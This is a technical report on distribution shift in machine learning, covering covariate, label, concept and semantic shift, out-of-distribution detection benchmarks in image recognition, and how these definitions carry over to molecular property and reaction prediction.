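# Semantic and non-semantic distribution shift: why learned models lose accuracy on new kinds of data

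## What distribution shift is and how it lowers accuracy

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is later used on. It can lower accuracy because a regularity the model learned from one collection of examples can weaken or vanish in another. For example, a model that makes few mistakes when classifying one family of compounds as toxic or harmless may make many on another family. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found six other names for the idea in the literature and proposed "dataset shift" for every case in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and use.

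Larger models still have this problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, gives the example of a model trained on data from before 2023, which may still give the footballer Lionel Messi's club as Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami.

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input X with a label Y. The tutorial *Machine Learned Force Fields* (2025) gives the examples of a picture labeled "dog", the coordinates of the atoms in a molecule labeled with an energy, and a list of physical properties labeled with a thermal conductivity. The task is classification if the labels come from a fixed list and regression if they are numbers on a continuous scale.

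### What training minimises

To train a model f, one first picks a loss ℓ, a number that scores a single prediction against the true label. The simplest loss for classification is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for regression the usual choice is the squared difference. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters of f until the average loss over the n training pairs is small:

$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

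Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this the empirical risk. They distinguish it from the true risk, the expected loss over the joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. If the training pairs are independent draws from P(X,Y), the empirical risk approaches the true risk as n grows. So with enough data, a low average training loss is good evidence of a low average loss on further draws from P(X,Y).

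A model f's performance on data from its training distribution P is not direct evidence of how it will perform on data from another distribution Q. The expected loss under Q averages the loss on individual examples with different weights than under P. Inputs on which f was always inaccurate may be more common under Q. Q may also include inputs that never occur under P, for which the training data determine neither f's output nor the correct label.

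Theory can offer a ceiling on the error under Q, at a price. In outline, the known bounds have the form

error on new data ≤ error on training distribution + shift in the inputs + shift in the labels given the inputs.

Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the last term of the bound, in earlier versions, has no definite value when new inputs fall outside the region that the training inputs cover, because any labelling rule is consistent with the training distribution there. To fix this, they pair each new input mainly with nearby training inputs and compare the labels in each pair. Their fix also requires that the model's output and the loss change no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. A low training error therefore gives an upper limit on the error on new data only when combined with an assumption about how far the data have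 moved, and the actual error may be well below that limit.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two equivalent ways to split it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the distribution of the inputs alone, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of labels for a given input. Similarly, P(Y) is the distribution of the labels alone, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs for a given label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the convenient pair depends on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. A disease causes its symptoms, so P(Y) and P(X|Y) suit a model that infers disease from symptoms. A molecule's structure largely determines how it behaves, so P(X) and P(Y|X) usually suit property prediction in chemistry.

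Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In *Understanding covariate shift in model performance*, McGaughey, Walters and colleagues (2016) describe a team that trains a model on one series of compounds to predict binding to hERG, a protein linked to heart toxicity, and then applies it to a structurally different series. The molecules change while what counts as binding stays the same. In five data sets from their own company, they used the earliest 75% of compounds for training and the rest for prediction. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart with high accuracy, so P(X) had clearly changed. The standard remedy is to weight each training compound by its probability in the new set divided by its probability in the old one. This gave no statistical improvement on any of the five data sets or on a sixth, public one, where accuracy was 82.95% with the weights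 and 82.73% without. This may be partly because weighting only changes how much each compound already in the training set counts.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Chemists have good reason to expect it. In *The pursuit of accurate predictive models of the bioactivity of small molecules*, Martinez-Mayorga, Rosas-Jiménez and colleagues (2024) examined the biological targets in ChEMBL, a public database of bioactivity measurements. They found that 11% of targets had equal proportions of active and inactive compounds, 58% had more actives, and 31% had more inactives. They suspect that projects searching for drug leads report their successes more readily. If a model trained on mostly active compounds is used on a screening library in which few compounds are active, the class proportions differ from those in training, even if the compounds within each class look the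 same as before.

A classifier that isn't adjusted when class proportions change may be only slightly less accurate than the best possible one. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two classes follow bell curves along one input variable, centred at −1.5 and 1.5 with variance 0.5. When the classes are equally common, the best dividing line is at 0. When the class centred at 1.5 rises to 80% of cases, the best line moves to about −0.23. A classifier that keeps the old line still misclassifies 1.7% of cases, while the best possible one would misclassify 1.3%.

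Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different label. For example, Martinez-Mayorga and colleagues report that molecules which look active in fast, large-scale screening commonly give conflicting results in a slower assay, so the same molecule can get a different label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning, calls concept shift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model estimates. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests ways of detecting harmful shift in models for tabular data, lists it as undetectable without labels for the new data.

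*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) altered either the class proportions or the inputs of the training set and tested every model on the same unaltered data. Changing the proportions lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding random noise to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points at a noise level of 0.10, and at 0.15 the models failed badly and erratically. Noise levels and changes in class proportions have no common scale, so the experiment does not prove that changing the inputs (covariate shift) generally lowers accuracy more.

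The three definitions overlap more than they appear to. Suppose a structural pattern is four times as common among active compounds as among inactive ones. A compound with the pattern then has an 80% chance of being active when half of all compounds are active, but only a 31% chance when a tenth are. This is label shift, because P(Y) has changed and P(X|Y) has not. But P(Y|X) has also changed, so the same case could count as concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid counting it twice by reserving "concept shift" for cases where P(X) stays constant.

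Several parts of the distribution can also change independently. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies the case in which the ratio of new to old probability is a function of x times a function of y, which covers any sequence of covariate and label shifts. Few joint shifts outside such special forms are tractable. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) rare and impossible to solve. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) also describes joint shifts as difficult, but calls them the most realistic kind. For chemistry, the second view seems closer to the truth, since a new set of compounds often comes with a new laboratory or assay.

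### Semantic and non-semantic shift

In semantic shift, the new data have labels that were absent from training, such as an unknown class of object or a number outside the training range. In non-semantic shift, the labels stay within those seen in training, but the inputs come in a different form or from a different category.

The terms "semantic shift" and "non-semantic shift" come from image recognition, and three plainer names are useful for work with molecules and materials. Label-range shift is semantic shift for numerical labels. For example, the training materials all melt below 500 °C and the new one melts at 900 °C. In a category shift, the new inputs belong to a group, such as a chemical element or a crystal type, that was absent from training and is not itself the label. In a form shift, the same kind of thing is recorded in a different form, such as a sketch instead of a photograph,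 a spectrum from another instrument, or a measured value instead of a computed one.

The distinction between semantic and non-semantic shift does not exactly match the three probabilistic definitions. A rise from 50% to 80% actives is a label shift but not a semantic shift, because both labels occur in training. A new label changes P(Y), but strict label shift also requires P(X|Y) to stay the same, and a label that never occurs in training has no earlier P(X|Y) to compare.

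Published papers use the terms "semantic shift" and "label shift" inconsistently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats them as the same thing. Tamang and colleagues define "concept/semantic" shift as a change in P(Y|X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the arrival of a new class as label shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as any difference in P(Y), which taken literally would include a change in class proportions alone.

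Unfamiliar inputs do not show which kind of shift has happened. Yang and colleagues note that a shift in the label distribution P(Y) naturally causes a shift in the input distribution P(X), so new labels usually come with unusual inputs. But *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields* (2025) observes that in molecules, the features can shift while the labels do not.

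### A drop with no change in the model

Suppose a model gets 5% of small molecules wrong and 30% of large ones. On a collection that is 90% small and 10% large, its average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. On one that is 30% small and 70% large, it is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%. The average error has tripled, although the model's error rate on each size of molecule has not changed.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this pattern sub-population shift. The data are a mixture of groups, each with its own fixed distribution, and only the mixing weights change. If the change in the example is reversed, the error falls from 22.5% to 7.5%. Because a shift can reduce error in this way, *When to Trust a PFN* separates harmful shift from benign shift. In real data, accuracy can drop both because the mix changed and because the model does worse within some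 group, and statisticians have methods for estimating how much of the drop comes from each.

Size and error are linked in some tasks. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026) tested nine models on 300 molecules, divided into five groups by number of atoms. Success was 65.0% for molecules of 18 to 51 atoms and 38.0% for those of 108 to 202. At those rates, changing the mix of smaller and larger molecules from 90/10 to 30/70 would lower average success from 62.3% to 46.1%. Chemical type and structural complexity also varied with size in this set, so atom count may not be the cause.

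Larger molecules do not lower every model's accuracy. *MolSight* (2026) predicts properties from images of molecules and tests how well its model ranks compounds active against HIV above inactive ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.777 for molecules of up to 30 atoms and 0.769 for those of 31 to 60. It scored 0.653 for molecules of more than 80 atoms, but that group held only two active molecules, too few to support any conclusion.

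### Graph networks and computed labels

Many chemical models are graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The network computes a list of numbers for each atom from the atom's own features and those of its neighbours. A "readout" step then combines these lists into one for the whole molecule, for instance by averaging, and a final function computes the prediction from that list. *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023) describes this design in full.

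The choice of readout can greatly affect accuracy under shift. A sum over atoms tends to grow with the molecule, so for a molecule five times larger than any in training, the final function can receive inputs far outside its training range. *Toward universal excited-state machine-learned potentials* (2026) attributes the errors of X-MACE to this mechanism. X-MACE uses one such sum to predict the energy needed to excite a molecule's electrons. On larger test molecules, its average error was 0.21 electronvolts, compared with 0.17 for another model built on local excitations. The gap was much wider on 3,875 dyes absent from training, where the average errors were 0.96 and 0.29 electronvolts.

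The "true" labels in such work are often computed. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum calculation for molecules and solids, derives the energy from the density of the electrons. *Data-Efficient Machine learning for Predicting Dopant Formation Energies in TiO2 Monolayer* (2026), for example, measures a prediction's error as its distance from the DFT value, so a model with zero error would reproduce DFT's mistakes too. Later comparing the model's predictions with laboratory measurements is a form shift, and also a concept shift wherever the measured value for the same substance differs from the computed one.

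### Held-out splits, RMSE and R²

An ordinary test set is designed to resemble the training set, so it measures error without distribution shift. *Systematic Evaluation of Training Data Generation Strategies* (2026), for example, splits each data set into 80% for training, 10% for validation (used for decisions during training) and 10% for the final test, with the same spread of label values in each part.

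A held-out split deliberately keeps a chosen group or value range out of training to imitate a shift. The *Suiren-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares four models on a collection of molecules split by size, and all four did worse than on random splits. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) keeps all arrangements of one molecule's atoms on the same side of the split, since near-copies in both the training and test data would make the test too easy. In *Beware of R2*, Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015) would rather test on data from a separate source, such as newly synthesised molecules, than on a held-out split, but they concede that researchers rarely have such data.

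For classification, the share of wrong answers is a natural score. Regression has two common ones. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label, in the label's own units. R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the labels:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean label. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. R² can be negative on test data, which means the model does worse than always predicting the mean.

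R² can change even when the errors do not, because the spread of the labels is in its denominator. Alexander and colleagues show a data set whose R² rises from 0.49 to 0.79 when they add points over a wider range of values, although the RMSE stays the same. Held-out splits by label value often lower R², since they leave a narrow range of values for the test. For a model with an RMSE of 0.5, R² is 0.75 if the test labels have a standard deviation of 1, 0 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and −3 if it is 0.25. A large drop in R² on a held-out range is therefore weak evidence of failure until one has also checked the RMSE.

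## Photographs, sketches and unknown objects: where the two terms were defined

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it assigns one of them even to a picture of something not on the list. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to flag such pictures without training on any examples of them. To find out where their method worked, they separated two ways new pictures can differ from the training set.

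Let {y} be the set of classes in the training data. Under non-semantic shift, the new pictures come from a different distribution p_out(x, y), but their classes still belong to {y}. Under semantic shift, the new pictures come from p_out(x, ȳ) with {ȳ} ∩ {y} = ∅, so none of their classes occurs in the training data.

### The DomainNet experiment

DomainNet is a collection of pictures of 345 kinds of object in several styles. Hsu and colleagues put the first 173 kinds in group A and the other 172 in group B. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, only on photographs from group A ("real-A"). It correctly classified 73.6% of new photographs of the same kinds of object. They then tried to tell real-A photographs apart from three other sets: photographs of unknown objects (real-B), sketches of known objects (sketch-A) and sketches of unknown objects (sketch-B).

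A detector scores each picture, with higher scores meant for familiar pictures, and flags those below a threshold as unfamiliar. The simplest score is the highest class probability in the classifier's output. The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. On a percentage scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

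| Test set | What differs from training | AUROC, highest class probability | AUROC, Hsu and colleagues' score | Share flagged by their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real-B | classes (semantic shift) | 75.1 | 69.8 | 14.0% |
| sketch-A | form (non-semantic shift) | 75.5 | 84.5 | 37.5% |
| sketch-B | both | 81.8 | 89.1 | 44.1% |

The last column uses a threshold that lets through 95% of the familiar photographs. At that setting, 86% of the photographs of unknown objects also get through.

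Hsu and colleagues concluded that semantic shift is the hardest to detect and that the two shifts together are the easiest. The ranking is clear for their own score, but when the score is the highest class probability, the gap between real-B and sketch-A is only 0.4 points. There are also small exceptions, such as a score based on distances between the network's internal features, which did slightly better on infographics of known objects (81.5) than of unknown ones (80.9).

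The new score was also worse than the simplest one on unknown objects, although much better on sketches. This suggests most of the improvement came from sensitivity to the form of a picture. On quick doodles, which look least like photographs, the new score reached 96.9 for known objects and 97.4 for unknown ones, so changing the class as well added almost nothing.

### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

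Classifiers often give high probabilities to pictures they have no basis for classifying. Hsu and colleagues cite a classifier of handwritten digits that assigned a probability of 91% to random noise. Their explanation is that a classifier's output takes for granted that the picture comes from the training distribution. If d_in stands for that assumption, the classifier estimates

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

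If a picture comes from outside the training distribution, the estimated probability that it comes from inside should be low, say 0.1. The probability that it comes from inside and also shows a dog must be lower still, say 0.09. The classifier divides the second probability by the first and reports "dog" with 90% confidence (0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9). This result hides how small both probabilities are, which would have been a warning that the picture is unlike the training data.

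Hsu and colleagues therefore built a network that computes a numerator h for each class and a shared denominator g, and they used the largest h as the detection score. The numbers 0.09 and 0.1 are only illustrative. The network never sees an unfamiliar picture in training, so nothing forces h and g to match the two probabilities. Unfamiliar inputs also don't always produce confident errors, since for some of them a network's output moves towards a constant prediction.

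### Detecting a shift and losing accuracy to it

How hard a shift is to detect is a separate question from how much it reduces accuracy. None of the classifier's 173 possible answers is right for a photograph of an unknown object, so its accuracy on real-B is zero by construction, and more training on group A cannot raise it. The best the classifier can do is decline to answer. For a sketch of a known object, the right answer is among the 173, so accuracy may fall a lot, a little or not at all, and better training may recover some of the loss.

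If one photograph in ten shows an unknown object, accuracy drops from 73.6% to 0.9 × 73.6% = 66.2%, even though the classifier is still as accurate on known objects. A detector using Hsu and colleagues' score would help only a little. Among 1,000 photographs, it would flag about 14 of the 100 unknown objects, along with 45 of the 900 known ones.

A shift that greatly reduces a model's accuracy can also be hard to detect. ImageNet-1K is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C contains the same photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 of the classes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had an accuracy of 70.1% on the original photographs, 64.8% on the renditions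 and 44.4% on the corrupted photographs. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) report that a ResNet-50 detected the renditions with an AUROC of 86.7 and the corrupted photographs with an AUROC of 67.9. The corrupted photographs therefore reduced accuracy more and were harder to detect, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two papers used different models and the renditions cover fewer classes.

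Wang and colleagues also proposed outlier-aware accuracy, a measure that combines the two questions. A decision is correct if the system accepts a picture and names its class correctly, or rejects a picture that the classifier would have got wrong. Rejecting a sketch that the classifier would have recognised is therefore a mistake. Averaged over thresholds, the highest class probability scored 0.661. The highest logit, the largest raw output before conversion to probabilities, scored slightly lower, at 0.658, although it had the better AUROC on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

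Better detection of unfamiliar pictures does not by itself make a classifier more accurate. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares methods that adjust a trained network's internal activations to make unfamiliar pictures easier to detect. On average, the methods left classification accuracy unchanged on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

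### Detectors that respond to style

If a classifier can still recognise a known object in a sketch, a detector that flags the sketch discards a correct answer. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that a detector should flag new classes but accept known classes in new styles. They built tests in which restyled pictures of known classes count as familiar.

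In one test, Yang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used similarly styled pictures of letters as the unknown class. In the conventional test, where only MNIST digits count as familiar, three scores based on the classifier's output had AUROCs of 88.8, 89.9 and 99.7. When they added digits from house numbers and postal mail to the familiar side, the AUROCs fell to 32.5, 29.0 and 25.5. An AUROC of 25.5 means that a random letter was scored as more familiar than a random digit about three times out of four. More than half of the digits in the test came from house numbers, so the exact figures depend on that mix.

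Yang and colleagues also tried a score that uses only the averages and standard deviations of features in the network's first layer. These capture contrast and texture but very little about which symbol the picture shows. The score still reached 99.8 in the conventional test on letters, better than all the standard methods, so a method can do almost perfectly on a test for new classes while measuring hardly anything except style.

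Their remedy is to estimate the overall probability of a picture's features and divide it by the probability of its style. This assumes that style and content vary independently. In the test with restyled digits, the method raised the AUROC for letters to 96.7. On ordinary colour photographs from CIFAR-10 it scored lower, at 69.3, probably because style is a useful clue there and the method cancels it.

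The problem also appears in medicine. Yang and colleagues tested a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one image bank, counting X-rays from two other sources as familiar and CT scans as unfamiliar. Using the highest class probability to separate them gave an AUROC of 11.3, so the CT scans usually ranked as more familiar than the X-rays. The team's own scoring method reached 99.5. The two other sources together supplied only 375 images, but 11.3 is far too low to be explained by chance alone.

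### Two axes and no sharp boundary

Wang and colleagues describe the two shifts as separate axes, so a picture can lie far along either one or both. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the attributes that determine a picture's class, such as the shape of a bird's beak. Covariate shift, the name most later papers use for non-semantic shift, is a change in the distribution of attributes that can vary without changing the class, such as the background. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. For this system, a bicycle is a new class, while a car at night is a known class under new conditions.

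To measure semantic shift on its own, they used *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022), which some of the same researchers had created. It takes unknown classes from a larger version of ImageNet and sorts them into "Easy" and "Hard" by how close they are in meaning to the training classes. With the highest logit as the score, Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 80.3 on the Easy classes and 75.1 on the Hard ones. Both results fall between those for corrupted pictures (67.9) and artistic renditions (86.7). Hsu and colleagues' ranking is therefore not a general rule, since a mild change of form can be harder to detect than a new class, and the size of a shift can matter more than its kind.

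Long and colleagues also question whether "new class" has a sharp boundary. They compare it to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains one by one from a heap of sand and cannot say which removal made it stop being a heap. ImageNet-1K has a class for the African elephant, but a conventional test could count a picture labelled "African bush elephant" as an unknown object because that label is not on the list. Labels also overlap, as "corn" and "food" do, and they often omit things in the picture. For example, a photograph labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is one of the known classes.

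Long and colleagues instead measure how much each picture differs from those in ImageNet-1K. They represent a picture by CLIP's list of numbers and use pairs of text descriptions to learn how to split that list into two parts, one that should change with the object and one that should change with the style. A new picture's distance from nearby ImageNet-1K pictures in the first part gives its semantic shift, and its distance in the second part gives its covariate shift. They divided each kind of shift into eight levels and sorted more than 11 million pictures into the resulting grid of 64 groups.

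Most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the smallest and the largest semantic shift. Larger covariate shifts made detection slightly worse for most of them. Ordinary photographs vary little in style, so Long and colleagues also generated pictures in 51 artistic styles. Several detectors did better on these pictures as the style became more extreme, because a drastic style such as paper cut-out made a picture look unfamiliar regardless of what it showed.

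The grid measures the two axes imperfectly. Long and colleagues classified ImageNet-1K pictures from the style half alone with 7.3% accuracy, against 0.1% for random guessing, so that half still holds some information about the object. The two shifts also tend to occur together. Of about a million pictures at the lowest semantic level, nine were at the second-highest covariate level and none at the highest. Collections of real pictures may therefore hold few examples of one shift at full strength without the other.

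### Current vision models

Larger models are much better at detecting new classes. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) used a large version of CLIP and a dictionary. The method groups the training pictures, finds a word for each group, and checks whether a new picture matches those words better than the rest of the dictionary. On six sets of unknown classes, the AUROC ranged from 91.5 to 99.0. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, the method also accepted a quarter of the unknown ones on average.

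Such results are hard to compare with the DomainNet experiment, partly because CLIP was trained on an enormous collection of captioned pictures, which may include many examples of a class that is missing from ImageNet. Some older tests were also faulty. Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of one widely used set of "unknown" pictures overlaps in meaning with ImageNet. They chose their own six sets to keep this overlap small.

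New classes that resemble the known ones remain difficult for models that learned only from ImageNet-1K. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On the Hard classes from the benchmark by Vaze and colleagues, the AUROC ranged from 58.8 to 72.6. The 2026 paper's own method reached 72.6 on those classes and 98.6 on handwritten digits. The digits differ from ImageNet photographs in form as well as class, so the higher score is weak evidence of how well the method detects a difference in class alone.

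The method compares the features active in several layers of the network with the average for the predicted class. Blur, noise and similar damage stood out best in earlier layers, and in the final layer the damaged pictures largely overlapped with the originals. Artistic renditions and one set of new classes both stood out best in the final layer, so the layer where a shift stands out best does not reliably indicate what kind of shift it is.

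Changes of form can also make new classes harder to detect. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies streams of pictures in which known and unknown objects undergo the same change, such as a change in the weather. Detectors that rely on the training distribution dropped to an AUROC of around 50, which is chance. A method that adjusts to the stream as it arrives beat existing methods by at least 9 points on ImageNet.

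A detector's warning does not show which kind of shift has happened, because different distributions can produce exactly the same scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any detector that reduces a picture to one number. If two different pictures have the same score, making the first more common and the second rarer by the same amount leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that unknown objects and damaged photographs are an example. The evidence for that comes from the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, where several kinds of shift were easy to tell from familiar pictures but their scores overlapped heavily with each other.

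Jaziri and colleagues instead compute several measures at many stages of a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Their method uses the resulting list of numbers to detect a shift and identify its type. They treat each kind of damage and each new data set as a separate type, so the method needs examples of a type before it can identify it.

### One term with several meanings

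Most of these papers reserve "semantic shift" for new classes. *OODBench* (2026), a test for large models that handle both pictures and text, requires the training and test data to share no labels, as Hsu and colleagues did. Other work uses the term more broadly. The survey by Yang and colleagues uses it for a change in P(Y), the one by Tamang and colleagues for a change in P(Y|X), and the safety review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* for both.

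One example shows that these definitions conflict. Suppose a classifier learns from equal numbers of photographs labelled "cat" and "dog". Some photographs show a cat and a dog side by side, with the dog on the left in half of them. These are labelled by the animal on the left, so every photograph has exactly one correct label. Now consider three changes, each made on its own.

| Change after training | New classes? | Change in P(Y)? | Change in the label for a given photograph? |
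|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the photographs now have the label "dog" | no | yes | no |
| Photographs of foxes appear | yes | yes | no definite answer |
| The label now names the animal on the right | no | no | yes |

The safety review would call all three changes semantic shift. Under the new-class definition, only the foxes qualify. A definition based on P(Y|X) is hard to apply to them, because the training distribution contains no photographs of foxes and so does not determine their labels. Yet Tamang and colleagues' own example of semantic shift is a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

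Some papers use two definitions. Wang and colleagues first define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same, and later as the arrival of new categories. Their bicycle example fits the second definition but normally not the first, because photographs of a new kind of object also change P(X). Karmacharya and colleagues define semantic shift through P(Y|X) but test it only on data sets meant to contain new classes.

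The new-class definition is the easiest to apply because it only requires comparing two lists of labels, without estimating any probabilities. As with the two elephants, the answer depends on how fine the labels are. For numerical labels, the natural counterpart is label-range shift.

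## Molecules: carrying the definition over to numerical labels

It is harder to tell whether a number is new than whether a class is new. A solubility value with enough decimal places will almost never exactly match one in the training set, but most such values are not unusual. *Metric Learning-enhanced Optimal Transport for Biochemical Regression Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Courty and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines semantic shift as a molecule's property lying outside the range of the training values, and non-semantic shift as the molecule belonging to a kind absent from training. The final version, published in *Patterns* in 2023, includes MROT, a method for reducing errors under either shift.

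In their example of semantic shift, a model is trained on drugs with a low topological polar surface area and then has to predict high values. This property estimates how much of a molecule's surface belongs to polar atoms, and it is usually computed by adding up a contribution from each polar fragment. A drug with a higher value than any in training must contain more polar fragments, or different ones, so its structure is probably unfamiliar too. But the rule that determines the label is the same, so a model that had learned to add up the right contributions would still be accurate far outside the training range, whereas an image classifier can never output a class that is missing from its list.

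Their examples of non-semantic shift include moving from small molecules, such as those made of two different atoms, to macromolecules such as nucleic acids, and moving between covalent, ionic, metallic and molecular crystals. Both of these are category shifts. Their last example, moving from simulated to experimental data, is a form shift.

### Where the definition needs repair

Wu and colleagues describe semantic shift in two ways that don't agree. The first is that a new label lies outside the training range. The second is a formula for the label sets of the training data (Y^s) and the new data (Y^t), Y^s − Y^t ≠ ∅, which means that some training values are missing from the new data. Suppose the training labels run from 0 to 8:

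| Range of the new labels | Is any new label outside the training range? | Are any training values missing from the new data? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | yes | yes |
| 0 to 10 | yes | no |
| 3 to 5 | no | yes |
| 0 to 8 | no | no |

The formula leaves out the second row, where a model has to predict unfamiliar values, and includes the third, where it doesn't. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation for Holistic Counting under Label Gap*, which deals with numerical labels for images, calls cases like the third row "partial" because the new label set is a subset of the old one. Only the first condition describes a label-range shift.

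Even that condition is fragile. The two most extreme training examples determine the range, so one mislabelled molecule can widen it greatly. The range also ignores gaps in the training values. If they all lie between 0 and 1 or between 9 and 10, a value of 5 counts as familiar although the model has no examples near it.

Whether an unseen category is a semantic shift depends on what the model predicts. For an image classifier, a new kind of object is a semantic shift because the kind of object is the label. For a model that predicts melting points, an unseen category such as "metallic crystal" is a non-semantic shift because it only describes the input. The same category would be a semantic shift if the task were to name the type of crystal.

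The two shifts can also occur together. A nucleic acid has far more atoms than a two-atom molecule, so any property that grows with size, such as total energy, is likely to fall outside the training range as well. A model's error on nucleic acids would then not show whether the new category or the new range caused it.

The move from simulated to experimental data fits the definition least well, because it can be a concept shift as well as a form shift. A few measurements would be enough to correct the model if the experimental values were always 10% lower than the simulated ones, but many more would be needed if the difference varied irregularly between materials.

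### The same change under different tasks

Retrosynthesis starts from a molecule that a chemist wants to make and works backwards to simpler molecules that could react to form it. *RetroOOD* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) treats the reaction template as the label. A template is a rule that records how the connections between atoms change in a reaction. No template occurs in both the training data and the shifted test data, so its "label shift" is a semantic shift in this report's terms.

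They also changed the target molecules while keeping the mix of templates the same, so that a change in the mix would not distort the result. Within each template, they sorted the reactions by the size of the target molecule and held out those with the largest molecules. They did the same for the scaffold, the core structure of a molecule.

Yu and colleagues trained five models on USPTO-50K, a public collection of reactions from patents. The models' first suggestion was right 53.9% of the time on average for molecules of familiar size and 36.2% of the time for larger molecules. Unseen templates caused a larger drop in the average, from 51.2% to 23.6%.

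A model can be right even when the correct template is new, because these templates include some of the atoms around the reacting ones, so several of them can describe the same reaction. The model can then reach the right starting molecules with a template it already knows. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with minimal templates, which cover only the centre of the reaction, so that each reaction fits exactly one. Accuracy dropped to 0.0% for MHN, which chooses from known templates, and to 2.8% for Molecular Transformer, which writes out the starting molecules as text. How new a label is depends on how finely one divides the labels, as with the two elephant labels in ImageNet.

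Other chemists predict a number for each reaction. *Towards out-of-distribution generalizable predictions of chemical kinetic properties* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) predicts either the energy barrier a reaction has to cross or its rate constant, which measures how fast it runs. It treats the mechanism, the way a reaction proceeds, as a category of input. An unfamiliar type of reaction is therefore a category shift when the label is the energy barrier, although it is a semantic shift in retrosynthesis.

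Their scheme has three levels: the structure of the molecules, the conditions (temperature and pressure) and the mechanism. All three describe inputs, so the scheme has no separate place for label-range shift, although a change in conditions can cause one. In the simplest formula for the rate constant,

$$k = A \exp\left(\frac{-E_a}{RT}\right)$$

E_a is the barrier, T the temperature, R the gas constant and A a factor fitted to data. For a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, heating from 300 to 600 kelvin makes the reaction about 22,500 times as fast. The new rate may be far higher than any in the training set, or it may be ordinary if that set also includes naturally fast reactions.

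Wang and colleagues divide each level further into covariate and concept shift, but they define both through groups of reactions. Under their concept shift, the groups are equally common in training and in the test, but the distribution of labels within a group changes. This is a looser meaning than a change in P(Y|X), because it does not require any single reaction to get a new label. If most of the large molecules in training have high barriers and most of those in the test have low ones, the label distribution for "large" has changed even though each reaction's barrier is the same.

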